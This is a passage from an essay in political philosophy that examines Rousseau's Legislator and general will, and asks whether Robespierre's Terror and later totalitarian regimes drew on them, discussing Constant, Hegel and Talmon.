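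Rousseau had once been closer to the mayor's position. In the *Discourse on Political Economy*, he wrote that leaders need only be just to be sure of following the general will, and that a well-intentioned government rarely needs to call an assembly. In the Geneva Manuscript, a draft of *The Social Contract*, he considered whether a people might accept a trusted master, as long as the people alone judged whether his will was really the general will. Neither idea appears in the final version of *The Social Contract*. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* argues that he was ruling out ways to claim knowledge of the general will without the people's deliberation. The scholar Robert Derathé suggested a simpler reason for the contrast with the *Discourse*, that it was about government rather than sovereignty. That may explain the contrast, but it does not explain why Rousseau cut the passage about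 the master.

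## Who forms the people's will before the people can express it?

Rousseau's remedy for bad decisions was to ask citizens the right question and count their answers. This works only if citizens already care about the common interest and can recognise it, and Rousseau did not think people were born that way. To explain where such citizens come from, he introduced the Legislator, a founder who drafts a people's first laws and shapes its character but has no power to command.

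### Good laws and good citizens

Before it was a town, the reservoir town might have been forty farms along a valley, each with its own well. If someone proposed a law requiring the farms to share their water in dry years, farmers with deep wells would see an immediate loss and a benefit that would mostly go to others. After thirty years under the law, their children might think of the water as common property and vote for the law without hesitation, but the farmers would have to pass it first.

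Rousseau saw this circle in the founding of any state. People judge a plan of government by their private interests, so they have trouble seeing what they would gain from the "continual privations" that good laws impose. For a new people to choose such laws, "the effect would have to become the cause", because the public spirit that the laws produce would have to exist before the laws did. In *Between Decision and Deliberation*, the political theorist Bonnie Honig (2007) compares this to the chicken and the egg and asks whether good people or good law comes first.

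Forcing a law on the farmers would not break the circle, because the law would not be their own. Rousseau thought argument would also fail, because the ideas are too general and the benefits too distant for people who have never lived under such laws.

### A founder without an office

Rousseau's ideal lawgiver would understand every human passion without feeling any, and would care about our happiness without depending on us to be happy. He writes that "it would take gods to give men laws." A human being who attempts it must feel capable of "changing human nature" by turning individuals who can manage alone into parts of a larger whole. He has to take away their own powers and give them new ones that they can use only with other people's help. In the valley, he might replace the forty wells with one cistern whose gates take several farms to operate, so that the farmers would have to think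 about their neighbours every day.

Because the Legislator has so much influence over people, Rousseau makes him neither a magistrate nor the sovereign. If he also governed, his laws would serve his own passions. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, gave up the throne before making its laws. Many Greek cities had foreigners write their laws, and Rousseau says Geneva did the same and benefited. In a footnote he praises the theologian John Calvin, a Frenchman, for his large part in drawing up Geneva's edicts.

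These examples are less reassuring than Rousseau suggests. According to Plutarch, Lycurgus had thirty leading men go armed into the marketplace at dawn to frighten his opponents. Calvin held no seat on Geneva's councils, but he led the city's pastors until his death, and they closely watched how people lived.

The Legislator can use neither force nor argument, so he has to rely on religion. He attributes his own wisdom to the gods, which lets him succeed in "persuading without convincing". Rousseau's models include Moses and Muhammad, and he quotes Machiavelli's remark that every extraordinary lawgiver has turned to God because people would not otherwise have accepted the laws. Rousseau knew that frauds could do the same. He says anyone can carve stone tablets, bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear, but only wisdom produces institutions that last. This test may help a historian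 looking back over ten centuries, but the farmers have to decide whether to believe the Legislator before they can know whether his institutions will last.

### Can a vote check the Legislator?

Rousseau's main safeguard is that the Legislator's draft becomes law only if the people approve it in a free vote. He notes that even the decemvirs told the Romans that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent, though they later banned the assemblies anyway.

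Rousseau adds two other protections. The first is that a people should receive its laws in a time of peace and plenty, because usurpers use public terror to pass laws that people would never accept "in cold blood". He considers this timing one of the surest ways to tell a legislator from a tyrant. The second is that a people may always change its laws, even good ones. The mayor would need to answer Rousseau's question about a people that chooses to harm itself: "who can have a right to stop it?"

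Whether the vote can serve its purpose depends partly on when it takes place. If the farmers vote before they have lived under the water law, then on Rousseau's account they cannot yet see its merits. They may approve it because they think a god wrote it, and so decide whether to obey the god instead of whether the law is good for the valley. If their children vote thirty years later, they will understand the law much better, but they may like it only because they grew up with it.

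The children's approval of the law is evidence that it is good only if they would have been less likely to approve a bad one. Suppose the law is equally likely to be good or bad, and people raised under a good law have a 90 percent chance of approving it. If people raised under a bad law are just as likely to approve it, the probability that an approved law is good is still 50 percent. If they would approve a bad law only 60 percent of the time, approval raises that probability to 60 percent, and if only 30 percent of the time, to 75 percent. So the vote can be good evidence even when upbringing has influenced everyone, as long as the voters can still tell a bad law from a good one. A ruler who had taken that ability away could produce the approval and then cite it as proof that the law is good.

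Whatever a vote shows about a law, it also lets the people reject it. The Legislator therefore has to propose something they will accept, and Rousseau advises him to study them first, as an architect tests the ground before building. The power to refuse is worth less if the Legislator has also shaped the people's idea of what they could refuse, but it is still more than the mayor allowed the 600 who voted against the reservoir.

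### Schools, censors and a civic creed

The Legislator's work continues after the vote. Rousseau thought the most important laws were the ones in citizens' hearts: morals, custom and above all public opinion. He writes that the great legislator attends to these "in secret" while seeming to be busy with particular regulations. This is hard to reconcile with the free vote, because people cannot approve or reject something they don't know is happening.

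Rousseau's other writings describe how a state might keep forming opinion. In the *Discourse on Political Economy*, he says that the most absolute authority reaches into a person's inmost being and works on the will as much as on actions. He wanted public officials to bring children up together, as equals, and to teach them to respect the laws and the general will. In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, written in the early 1770s, he says a Polish child should know the country's products at ten, its provinces at twelve, its history at fifteen and its laws at sixteen. He also says children should play together in public to get used to rules and to being seen by their fellow citizens.

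For adults, Rousseau recommends a censorship modelled on the Roman officials who supervised morals. His censors declare what the public already thinks about honour and decency, and their decisions are void as soon as they depart from it. But he also says they can sometimes settle an opinion that is still uncertain. A French royal edict referred in passing to people who were "cowards enough" to bring seconds to a duel, and the custom disappeared. When the kings also declared duelling itself cowardly, the public took no notice because it had already made up its mind. Where people are undecided, it would be difficult to say afterwards whether such censors had reported the public's opinion or created it.

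The civil religion is much more coercive. Rousseau wanted citizens to profess that a powerful and benevolent God exists, that there is an afterlife in which the just are happy and the wicked suffer, and that the social contract and the laws are sacred. This creed also forbids intolerance. The state cannot force anyone to believe it, but may banish those who don't, as unfit for society. Anyone who publicly accepts the creed and then acts as if he does not believe it is to be put to death for lying before the law. In 1794, Robespierre promoted a civic cult with a similar creed.

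In the same chapter, Rousseau complains that the national religions of the ancient world were "founded on lies and error" and made people credulous. The complaint applies equally to a Legislator who pretends that a god dictated his laws. Rousseau might reply that a new people needs the story and an established one can do without it, but he never explains when or how anyone would tell the people the truth.

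### The tutor's pupil

*Emile*, Rousseau's book on education, follows a boy whose tutor arranges almost everything that happens to him. To teach Emile about property, the tutor helps him plant beans and tells him they are his. Then the boy finds them torn up. The gardener, Robert, explains that he had already sown melons there and the beans ruined them. Emile works out, apparently for himself, that he cannot own a crop on land that someone else was already working.

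Rousseau advises teachers to shape what a pupil wants. The pupil should do only what he wants, but "he ought to want to do nothing but what you want him to do". Rousseau adds that no subjection is so complete as one that keeps the appearance of freedom, because it captures the will itself. A critic of rulers who claim to know the people's true will could make the same point as an objection.

Rousseau's novel *Julie, or the New Heloise* (1761) includes a similar figure, Wolmar, a landowner who organises Sunday games and dances to keep his servants out of the taverns. A guest who admires the arrangement says the master's whole art is to hide constraint behind pleasure or interest, so that the servants think they want whatever he makes them do.

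*Rousseau's Images of Authority* (Shklar, 1964) explains why a writer so attached to freedom kept inventing such figures. Rousseau believed that people are free by nature but will enslave one another if left to themselves, so someone has to intervene. Shklar finds the Legislator the least convincing of these figures. *On compacts, authority and liberty in Rousseau* (Waksman, 2024) also compares the three and concludes that in Rousseau, freedom cannot be established without authority, even though his political principles treat everyone as equals.

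The comparison with the tutor only partly justifies the Legislator. A child needs someone else to decide for him, and Rousseau expects him to grow up, but the farmers are already adults. As a young man, Emile does consent to his tutor's authority, and begs him not to give it up just when Emile needs it most. But by then the tutor has spent many years arranging what Emile wants, so his consent raises the same difficulty as the vote of the farmers' children.

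### A problem that returns

Rousseau presents the circle as a difficulty for new states. Honig reports that the political theorist William Connolly credits him with seeing the problem but thinks he made it look temporary by placing it at the state's founding. Connolly thinks this hides coercion that continues afterwards, and he uses the family as an example. Rousseau treats women's subordination as natural. Only the husband has a say, so each household seems united and can contribute a single will to the search for the general will.

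Honig argues that the problem recurs every day, because children are born, immigrants arrive, and settled citizens change their minds or disagree about what citizenship requires. The state keeps teaching all of them to be members in ways they did not choose, so the people is never complete and never forms its will without having been influenced.

This leads Honig to defend the Legislator against Seyla Benhabib, who objects that Rousseau trades legitimacy, which comes from the people's will, for the rationality of someone outside it. Honig answers that the Legislator has much less control than this implies. The people have to decide whether he is genuine, and they may change their minds, as the Israelites did more than once about Moses. How long his laws last does not show whether he is genuine, since a state can survive through force or luck. In *Democracy, feminism and language* (2025),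 an interview with Andrea Greppi and colleagues, Honig concludes that a lawgiver cannot exercise power until people recognise him, and that ordinary citizens need not obey whenever a ruler speaks.

Honig is right that the Legislator needs followers. But this doesn't fully answer Benhabib, because people can recognise a leader for bad reasons, including ones he gave them. Honig's argument is stronger against the mayor. If schools, laws and customs are always shaping what people want, it is doubtful that there is a finished true will beneath the vote for a ruler to discover. Votes reflect the same influences, but people who vote regularly can correct the effects of earlier votes and earlier teachers.

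### Forming judgment and supplanting it

Rousseau's defenders can say that every education forms the will. Nobody chooses their first language or the people who teach them to share. Rousseau wrote that opinion, rather than nature, decides what every people enjoys. If influence alone made a will someone else's, nobody would have a will of their own. And if a town refused to teach its children anything about water, the orchard owner would shape their views on it instead.

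So the objection must be to particular kinds of influence. Suppose one school in the town teaches its pupils to read rainfall records and has them argue both sides of the reservoir question. Another teaches its pupils songs about the reservoir and leaves the wet years out of the records. Both schools may produce pupils who favour the reservoir, but if it is a mistake, only the first school's pupils are likely to notice. Their approval is also better evidence because, as in the earlier calculation, it depends more on whether the reservoir is any good.

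It also matters whether people would keep a belief after learning how they came to hold it. Emile could discover years later that his tutor had planned the episode with the beans and still think that Robert was right about the melons. Farmers who accepted the water law because a god had dictated it would lose their reason for accepting it if they found out about the trained bird. They might still keep the law because it had worked well, but that would be a new reason, and they could have it only if they were allowed to examine the law's results. This test is imperfect, since a thorough enough upbringing could also teach people to approve of the deception.

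Whether Emile learns to judge for himself is hard to say. At the end of the book, married and about to become a father, he asks the tutor to go on advising and governing the couple, because he will need him for as long as he lives. This suggests that the tutor has not formed his judgment. But Rousseau also began a sequel, in which the tutor has gone, the marriage breaks down and Emile becomes a slave in Algiers. There, without anyone arranging it for him, he persuades his fellow slaves to stop working for a cruel overseer.

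## Did Robespierre and the Jacobins rule in the name of the general will?

In August 1789 the French National Assembly adopted part of Rousseau's account of law. Article 6 of its Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen defines law as "the expression of the general will" and requires it to be the same for everyone. But it lets citizens take part in making law through representatives, whereas Rousseau had held that nobody can will on a people's behalf. France's roughly 28 million people could not meet in one place, so the deputies needed to explain how a few hundred men could express the will of the whole nation.

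According to Project Gutenberg's *Projet de la constitution française de 1791*, Maximilien Robespierre, a lawyer from Arras, at first cited Rousseau to oppose a draft constitution that delegated legislative power to an assembly and gave the king a share in it. He said that legislative power was the essence of sovereignty and that under the draft not even the shadow of a general will would remain. Two years later he was the best-known leader of the Jacobins, a network of political clubs. From July 1793 until his death a year later, he sat on the Committee of Public Safety, which directed the war and much of the government. He never ruled alone, since the committee had about a dozen members and the National Convention, the elected assembly, renewed its powers every month.

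### Whether to ask the people about the king

On 10 August 1792, armed Parisians and provincial volunteers stormed the royal palace, and the monarchy fell. Voters then elected the Convention, though New World Encyclopedia's *National Convention* puts the turnout at 11.9 percent. In December the Convention tried Louis XVI. Several deputies, mostly from the faction now called the Girondins, wanted to refer his sentence to the primary assemblies, the local meetings in which citizens voted. They argued that asking the people could do no harm if they wanted the king dead, and that the Convention had no right to order his execution if they didn't.

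Robespierre answered on 28 December, in a speech printed in *Discours par Maximilien Robespierre*. He had no doubt that the majority wanted the king's death. He said it had made this clear on 10 August, the only time it had expressed its own will. He thought the assemblies would give a false answer, because farmers would not leave their fields, artisans could not leave their workshops and the soldiers were at the front. He expected former nobles and clever lawyers to dominate the meetings. He said the majority had courage and good morals, but rogues often fooled it.

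This objection to the proposed vote is partly fair. Rousseau wanted every vote counted, and a meeting that labourers and soldiers cannot attend leaves many out. But that is a reason to organise a better vote, and Robespierre was too pessimistic about the farmers. The Convention held a popular vote on a new constitution the following July, and the historian Serge Aberdam estimates in the Université populaire de Toulouse's *Le vote populaire* that about two million people gave up a day of the harvest to attend. Robespierre's evidence was also weak, because an uprising in Paris does not show what people in Brittany thought about executing the king.

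Rousseau's rules don't clearly show that Robespierre was wrong to oppose a popular vote on the king's sentence. Sentencing one man is a particular act, which Rousseau left to magistrates. But he reserved the power of pardon to the sovereign, and a vote on whether to spare the king comes close to that. Robespierre argued that the people had given this task to the Convention, and he could have relied on that alone. But he also claimed to know how an honest vote would come out. He argued that either intrigue or love of liberty would govern the assemblies, and that if love of liberty did, the voters would despise deputies who had not dared to decide. By that reasoning, a vote for mercy could only have been evidence of intrigue.

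Robespierre also distrusted vote counts inside the Convention. "On this earth, virtue is always in the minority," he told it, as translated in *Robespierre’s Second Speech (28 December 1792)*. He was defending the minority's right to speak, which is reasonable. But a man who believes that most of the nation is virtuous, and that the virtuous usually lose votes, can claim the people's support after any result. The Convention rejected the appeal to the people on 15 January 1793, by about 420 votes to 285, and Louis went to the guillotine six days later.

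### A purge and a suspended constitution

Between 31 May and 2 June 1793, Parisian militants and the National Guard surrounded the Convention until it ordered the arrest of 29 Girondin deputies. Robespierre had called for an uprising against corrupt deputies a few days earlier. Rousseau would have let the people dismiss its agents, but Paris had not elected most of these deputies, and he held that the will of part of the people is a particular will, not the general will. Three weeks later the Convention adopted the same principle in its new constitution, whose declaration of rights forbade any portion of the people to exercise the power of the whole. About 13 departments revolted after the purge. In October the Revolutionary Tribunal, a political court in Paris, condemned 21 Girondins to death.

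The constitution of June 1793 was in some ways close to Rousseau. It placed sovereignty in all French citizens, and under it the people "deliberates upon the law" (CHNM, *Constitution of 1793*). The Convention planned to send each bill to the communes, where it would become law unless enough primary assemblies objected within forty days. If people were free to object, this fits Rousseau's rule that silence implies consent. In the popular vote on the constitution, the official count was about 1.8 million in favour and 12,000 against. Many assemblies voted aloud, so fear may have reduced the opposition, but Aberdam estimates that 40 to 45 percent of eligible men took part. Women tried to take part in about a hundred cantons.

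Many assemblies also drew up their own demands and sent envoys to take them to Paris. Aberdam says the Convention distrusted these envoys, who had just been directly elected. The Convention's own deputies had been elected indirectly the year before, and had since let an armed crowd remove some of their colleagues.

On 10 October the Convention set aside the constitution, which never came into force, and declared the government "revolutionary until the peace". The same decree, as reproduced in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*, ordered garrisons into disloyal cities and required the rich to pay for them.

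Robespierre defended the delay on 25 December in his *Rapport sur les principes du gouvernement révolutionnaire*. He compared the constitution to a ship that nobody should launch in a storm. A government could make this argument from emergency without claiming anyone's consent. But he added that the French people had "ordered" the Convention to wait for calm, and that their wishes were unanimous. Some clubs and petitioners had asked the deputies to stay in office, but the people as a whole had never voted for a delay, and 1.8 million of them had just voted for the constitution. Robespierre reasoned here much as the mayor of the reservoir town does.

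Rousseau could have supplied a better defence, though the Jacobins did not meet its conditions. In Book IV of *The Social Contract*, he lets a state in mortal danger appoint a dictator who suspends the laws. In such a case "there is no doubt about the general will", he writes, because the people want above all that the state should survive. The dictator may do anything except make laws. He silences the legislative power but "cannot represent it", and his term must be short and impossible to extend, like the six months the Romans allowed. The Convention kept making laws, and its emergency government was to last until peace, which had no set date.

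In his report on revolutionary government, Robespierre told the deputies that its theory was as new as the Revolution itself and that they would not find it in the books of political writers. The report never uses the phrase "general will". He argued that constitutional government protects individuals against public power, while revolutionary government has to protect public power against factions. Revolutionary government, he said, owes good citizens its full protection and the enemies of the people "only death".

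### How opponents stopped being part of the people

In *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy* (5 February 1794), Robespierre explained how to tell good citizens from enemies. He defined democracy as a state in which the people does what it can do well and leaves the rest to delegates. He said its driving principle is virtue, which he defined as love of country and its laws, and a preference for the public interest over every particular interest. Virtue in this sense resembles Rousseau's general will. Robespierre thought it came naturally to the people, which only has to love itself to love justice. Rousseau also relied on self-love, but only in a vote on a rule that binds everyone, and Robespierre left out the vote.

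Robespierre argued that officials are different because they have to sacrifice their own interests to the people's, so the Convention should watch them closely. "But what will control it, if not its own virtue?" he asked. In this argument, the people's authority passes to the deputies. Deputies who have mastered their private passions want what the people want and so can speak for them, but nobody outside the Convention checks whether they have mastered those passions. In December he had similarly said that love of country and of truth would distinguish an honest patriot's excesses from a crime. Rousseau trusted magistrates far less and relied on regular assemblies to check them.

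Robespierre warned in December 1793 that liberty would be lost if the revolutionary government fell into impure hands. In the 1794 translation of his February speech, *On the Principles of Political Morality, February 1794*, he threatens death to anyone who turns terror against peaceful citizens. But he offered those citizens no body they could appeal to.

If the people are virtuous and the government shares their virtue, the government's opponents cannot be speaking for the people. Robespierre divided these opponents into moderates, who urged the Convention to be weak, and "ultra-revolutionaries", who urged it to go too far, and said both were working for tyranny. He said a false patriot might oppose bold measures or exaggerate them, depending on the circumstances, so either caution or zeal could be a sign of treason. Within two months the Revolutionary Tribunal had sent leading figures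 of both groups to the guillotine, including Jacques Hébert and Georges Danton.

In the debate on the king, Robespierre had taken "the people" to mean the majority of the nation, including the poor. Later he said that "the only citizens in the Republic are the republicans", and that the government should "lead the people by reason and the people's enemies by terror". By then, belonging to the people depended on political loyalty. A government that defines the people this way will always have their consent, because anyone who withholds it no longer counts as one of them.

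The Jacobins could find some support in Rousseau, who wrote that a criminal who attacks the laws becomes an enemy of the state. But for Rousseau, the trial and judgment are "the proofs that he has broken the social treaty", so a court has to establish the crime before the state can treat anyone as an enemy. Robespierre complained that courts treated conspiracies like private lawsuits and that they insisted on testimony when everyone knew the truth. Rousseau also wrote that a state has no right to execute anyone it could safely leave alive, even as an example.

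### Suspects, sentences and the Supreme Being

The Law of Suspects of 17 September 1793 had already put a similar idea into practice. It ordered local committees to arrest people whose conduct, associations, speech or writings showed them to be enemies of liberty, and nobles who had not constantly shown their attachment to the Revolution. Perhaps 300,000 people went to prison. The law was general in form, since it named nobody, but almost everything depended on the particular judgments of committees of neighbours, who had to decide whether a person's attachment had been constant enough.

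On 10 June 1794, or 22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar, Robespierre's ally Georges Couthon carried a harsher law through the Convention. Its text, which Alpha History reproduces, counts among the enemies of the people those who tried "to mislead opinion" or "to corrupt the public conscience". Death was the only penalty, "moral" proof was enough to convict, and the accused lost their right to defence counsel. The tribunal's acquittal rate fell from about half in its early period to about a quarter. In the next seven weeks it condemned nearly 1,400 people, more than in the previous fourteen months. Anyone who told the government that the public disagreed with it now risked death, so the public's silence was poor evidence of what it wanted.

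*The Incidence of the Terror During the French Revolution* (Greer, 1935), the standard count, lists 16,594 formal death sentences, about 2,600 of them in Paris. Greer concluded from the indictments that the Terror was a system for repressing people who opposed the Revolution "in act or word". Estimates that include executions without trial and deaths in prison usually run from 35,000 to 45,000. At Nantes, the Convention's envoy Jean-Baptiste Carrier had prisoners drowned in the Loire, by some estimates 4,000 or more. The civil war in the Vendée, a region of western France, killed perhaps 200,000 people on both sides, and most historians count those deaths separately.

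Robespierre followed Rousseau most closely in religion. On 7 May 1794 he persuaded the Convention to recognise a Supreme Being and the immortality of the soul, two articles of Rousseau's civic creed. A month later he led a festival in Paris at which he set fire to a figure of Atheism. He was milder than Rousseau towards unbelievers. When a fellow Jacobin wanted to banish them, as Rousseau had proposed, Robespierre answered that this truth was better left in Rousseau's writings. But unlike Rousseau's Legislator, who holds no office, Robespierre tried to reform morals while sitting on a committee that could order arrests.

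### Explanations of the Terror

Historians disagree about how much such ideas contributed to the killing, and about whether "the Terror" is a good name for it. Simonin, in *Actualité de la Terreur*, describes the view that the men who overthrew Robespierre invented the label to discredit everything his government had done.

François Furet gave the best-known explanation based on ideology. According to *A Socialist History of the French Revolution*, he first held that the Jacobin republic had cut short the growth of constitutional government. In *Interpreting the French Revolution* (1978), he traced the problem to 1789. He argued that when the king lost his authority, power went to whoever could speak convincingly for the people. Since the people supposedly had one will, politicians could understand opposition only as a plot. This fits Robespierre's treatment of moderates and ultra-revolutionaries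 very well. But the deputies of 1789 used the same language, and they set up a constitutional monarchy without a revolutionary tribunal. The Girondins also appealed to the people's will, and concluded that the people should be consulted.

In *The Terror of Natural Right* (2009), Dan Edelstein puts less weight on the general will. He argues that the Jacobins drew on an older idea that someone who violates the laws of nature becomes an enemy of the human race, whom anyone may kill without the usual legal protections. Robespierre argued on 3 December 1792 that Louis was not a defendant and the deputies were not his judges, and he asked them to declare the king a criminal against humanity. A decree of March 1793 treated armed rebels similarly, allowing a military commission to have them executed within a day once it had confirmed who they were. Edelstein can explain these measures better than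 Furet can, because a ruler who punishes enemies of nature needs no theory about what the people want.

In Robespierre's February speech, however, the general will and natural right are hard to separate. He said that the laws of eternal justice are engraved in the hearts of all men, even that of "the tyrant who denies them". If so, the laws of nature are also what everyone wills deep down. Natural right also has a weakness as an explanation of the repression, since Americans had appealed to it in their revolution without killing on anything like this scale. It can explain the form the repression took, but not its timing or extent.

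War explains much more about where people died. Greer's figures place just over half of the death sentences in the west, around the Vendée, and about a fifth in the south-east, where cities had rebelled. Several departments had no executions at all. Gopnik, in *Was the French Reign of Terror Really Terrible?*, reports David Andress's view that the Jacobins were desperately defending the Revolution against foreign powers bent on restoring absolutism, rather than carrying out an intellectual programme. War explains the timing less well. Executions were most frequent in December 1793 and January 1794, when the republic was already defeating the rebels. *On Political Morality*, another translation of the February speech, includes a comment from its editors that the danger of invasion had also receded by then. The tribunal in Paris was at its deadliest in the summer of 1794, as French armies were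 winning in Belgium.

Timothy Tackett's *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution* (2015) uses letters and diaries to trace how rumours and real betrayals made the revolutionary elite more afraid. The king had tried to flee in 1791, and a leading general, Charles Dumouriez, defected to the Austrians in 1793. Such fear can outlast the danger that caused it, and it helps to explain why people who had opposed the death penalty, as Robespierre once did, came to support mass executions. But frightened governments do not always punish people for lacking virtue, so Tackett's account still needs something like the ideas Furet and Edelstein describe.

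Marisa Linton's *Choosing Terror* (2013) addresses the narrower problem of why the republic guillotined what the Dublin Review of Books' *There will be blood* (2013) calls "its former friends" as well as its enemies. The Jacobin leaders judged politicians by their sincerity, which nobody can prove. Friends knew enough about one another to be dangerous, and accusing a colleague could seem safer than waiting for him to accuse you. Linton's explanation accounts well for the deputies who died in Paris, but less well for the thousands of peasants shot in the west. It also fits Robespierre's own end. On 26 July 1794 he told the Convention that it contained conspirators but refused to name them all, so many deputies had reason to think he meant them. The next day they had him arrested and then declared him an outlaw. He was guillotined on 28 July without a trial, after the tribunal confirmed his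 identity.

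## Is Rousseau's theory a source of totalitarian rule?

People who had lived through the Terror soon argued about how far Rousseau was to blame for it. Benjamin Constant blamed the amount of power Rousseau gave to the people, and G. W. F. Hegel blamed a will that would accept no institutions. In the twentieth century, critics widened the charge and called Rousseau a source of totalitarian rule, in which a single party or leader claims authority over every part of life and tolerates no opposition. Jacob Talmon, writing after the Second World War, blamed the belief that politics has a single true answer.

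### Power that someone has to exercise

Constant, a Swiss-born writer and politician who settled in Paris in 1795, agreed with Rousseau that the general will is the only legitimate power. In *On the Sovereignty of the People*, a chapter he published in 1815, he argues that the law must express either the will of all or the will of some. If it expresses only the will of some, they need a right to rule the rest, and force cannot give them one. He wrote this during Napoleon's brief return to power, when, according to Liberty Fund's *Constant's Political Thought*, he also drafted the emperor's new constitution.

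Constant objects to unlimited power, whoever holds it. Rousseau argued that people who give up all their rights to the community on equal terms give themselves to nobody. Constant replies that this is true only while the sovereign is made up of everyone. When the sovereign has to act, somebody must act for it, and then "one gives oneself to those who act in the name of all". Those people can impose harsh terms on others without suffering from them. If the residents of the reservoir town give the community unlimited authority over land and water, the engineer who controls the sluice gates holds much of that authority day to day.

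Rousseau had tried to prevent this by ruling that nobody could represent the sovereign. Constant thought Rousseau had been frightened by the power he had created and had, in effect, declared that nobody could use it. That objection is unfair where citizens can meet to make laws, but it is serious in a country of 28 million. Rousseau had partly conceded the point. He reasoned that each citizen in a state of 10,000 has a ten-thousandth of the sovereign authority, while each citizen in a state of 100,000 has only a tenth as much, although the laws bind both just as fully. He concluded that liberty decreases as the state grows.

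Constant argued that dividing unlimited power between several bodies does not help, because they can combine. He wanted to limit the total amount of power by recognising rights that no authority may violate, including personal liberty, freedom of religion and opinion, and property. In his view, even a whole nation would be acting illegitimately if it oppressed one citizen.

This gives Constant an answer to the true-will claim that does not depend on what the people want. Despots appeal to the people's consent, and he replies that this consent, "were it real", could not authorise them, because the people cannot delegate a right they do not have. A mayor who jailed the reservoir's critics would be wrong even if everyone else in town truly wanted them jailed. This answer does not cover building the reservoir, which violates none of these rights if the town pays the owners of the flooded land.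 For that case, Constant would have to rely on his other principle, that no individual may subject the rest to his particular will.

He admitted that declaring such limits is not enough, and relied on public opinion and a balance of powers to enforce them. In its 1793 declaration of rights, the Convention promised freedom of the press and of worship, but this did little to protect the people brought before the Revolutionary Tribunal.

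Four years later, in his lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, Constant explained the error historically. For the citizens of ancient republics, liberty meant a share in collective power, and in return they let the community control their private lives. In Sparta, a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. People in large modern states have almost no influence on public decisions, so they would give up more than the ancients did for less in return. Constant thought the revolutionaries had overlooked this and tried to force France "to enjoy the good she did not want".

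In the lecture, he called Rousseau a "sublime genius" who loved liberty but had "furnished deadly pretexts for more than one kind of tyranny". He put much more of the blame on the abbé de Mably, who regretted that the law could reach only actions, not thoughts. His charge against Rousseau is milder than the ones that followed, because a theory can serve as a pretext for tyranny even if its author meant something else.

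### A will that accepts no institutions

Readers generally take Hegel's chapter "Absolute Freedom and Terror", in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), to be about Rousseau and Robespierre, though it names neither. Hegel imagines people who each regard their own will as the will of all. They cannot accept a limited place in society, such as membership of a guild, because they would then be willing only a part of the whole, so they abolish guilds and other separate bodies. But only a particular person or group can act, and whoever acts leaves the others out. The government is then just the faction that has won. It can only destroy, because any new institutions would divide people again. Its opponents may have done nothing yet, but it condemns them on suspicion because their offence is to will something different, and Hegel compares the deaths that follow to chopping a head of cabbage.

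This is a good description of France under the Law of Suspects, but it fits Rousseau less well. His state has magistrates with particular jobs, and he did not expect the sovereign to do their work. Strøm explains in *A Force of Freedom or a Fury of Destruction?* that Hegel's point is mainly about the legislature, where Hegel wanted different social groups to have separate roles. Rousseau did reject separate roles of that kind. But he also advised against giving new laws to an old people with settled customs, and he thought Corsica was the only country in Europe still fit to receive them. He can hardly have been recommending that France abolish its institutions and start again.

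Hegel does name Rousseau in the *Philosophy of Right*, where he complains that Rousseau built the state out of whatever individuals happen to want in common, and so made it a tool for their private ends. Strøm answers that Hegel confuses the general will with the will of all, and follows Neuhouser, who thinks Rousseau's argument starts from each person's interest in well-being and freedom. People can secure these only by cooperating under general laws, and they can keep such laws only if they care about the common good. On this view, living as a citizen is part of being free as well as a means to it.

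### Talmon's line from Rousseau to one-party rule

The word "totalitarian" dates from the 1920s, and scholars applied it to Rousseau soon afterwards. According to *Isaiah Berlin and the Origins of the ‘Totalitarian’ Rousseau* (Brooke, 2017), the most prominent scholar to argue the case at length before Talmon was Robert Nisbet, in a 1943 article. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1945 that "Hitler is an outcome of Rousseau; Roosevelt and Churchill, of Locke".

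Talmon, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the best-known version, *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy*, in 1952. He would not have agreed with Russell about Hitler, because he put the totalitarianism of race and nation in a separate tradition, which regards people as weak, corrupt and always in need of force. The "totalitarian democracy" he studied starts from individuals and their reason. Its believers think people can be perfected, and use force to hurry them towards a harmony they supposedly already want.

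Talmon follows this idea through three stages. In the mid-eighteenth century, French writers began to look for a "natural order" that would remove the causes of evil. In 1755 one of them, Morelly, described society as a marvellous automatic machine. The Jacobins then improvised a dictatorship to create such an order. Finally, Gracchus Babeuf, who plotted in 1796 to overthrow the French government and abolish private property, combined popular sovereignty with single-party rule. At his trial he read out passages from Rousseau, Mably and Morelly and asked why he should be punished for taking them seriously. Talmon saw modern communism as a continuation of this tradition.

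His argument can be set out as follows.

1. Politics has one true answer, a harmonious order that reason can discover.
2. Everyone wills that order deep down, so the general will exists before anyone votes.
3. An enlightened vanguard knows what the order is.
4. Therefore, when the vanguard coerces people who disagree, it carries out their own will and remains democratic.

This is very close to the mayor's reasoning, with a party in place of the mayor. Talmon's explanation is that those who believed this thought of people "as they were meant to be" rather than as they are.

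Rousseau comes closest to the first premise when he says that an outvoted citizen was mistaken. But he did not think one order suited everyone. He wrote that no form of government is best in all cases, and that laws should vary with a people's land and customs. Talmon dismisses such remarks as a tribute to political geography that mostly concerns economics. Talmon is partly right, since Rousseau's examples include a barren country that should turn to manufacturing and a fertile one that should farm, and Rousseau thought all good laws aim at liberty and equality. Still, Rousseau's text supports at most the view that a particular people can answer a particular question well or badly, which anyone who argues about a water tax also believes.

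There is better evidence for the second premise. If the general will stays pure while voters ignore it, something must exist before they vote. Talmon calls the general will "in the last resort a Cartesian truth", one that anybody who reasons clearly will recognise. But he also writes that for Rousseau the ideal order was "a matter of will", while the philosophers Helvétius and Holbach had treated it as something to be known. These descriptions are hard to combine, because a truth doesn't depend on anyone's decision, while for Rousseau a law needs the people's vote even if the common good exists beforehand.

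Rousseau gives the third premise almost no support. He did say that the wisest should govern the many, provided they govern for the people's benefit, but he was discussing officials who carry out laws the people have made. His Legislator knows better than the people but may not command them. A vanguard that both knew the general will and enforced it would combine roles he deliberately kept separate. A ruling party is also a faction, and Rousseau denied that any general will exists once one faction outweighs all the others. Talmon's conclusion needs all three premises, so Rousseau cannot have reached it by this argument.

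The critic Irving Kristol raised a different objection in *Two Varieties of Democracy* (Commentary, 1952). Talmon defined totalitarian democracy as a dictatorship "resting on popular enthusiasm", though he had shown how the Jacobins rigged elections. Kristol thought Talmon had accepted the myth he meant to expose, because a regime's belief that the people support it does not show that they do.

### Rousseau's defenders

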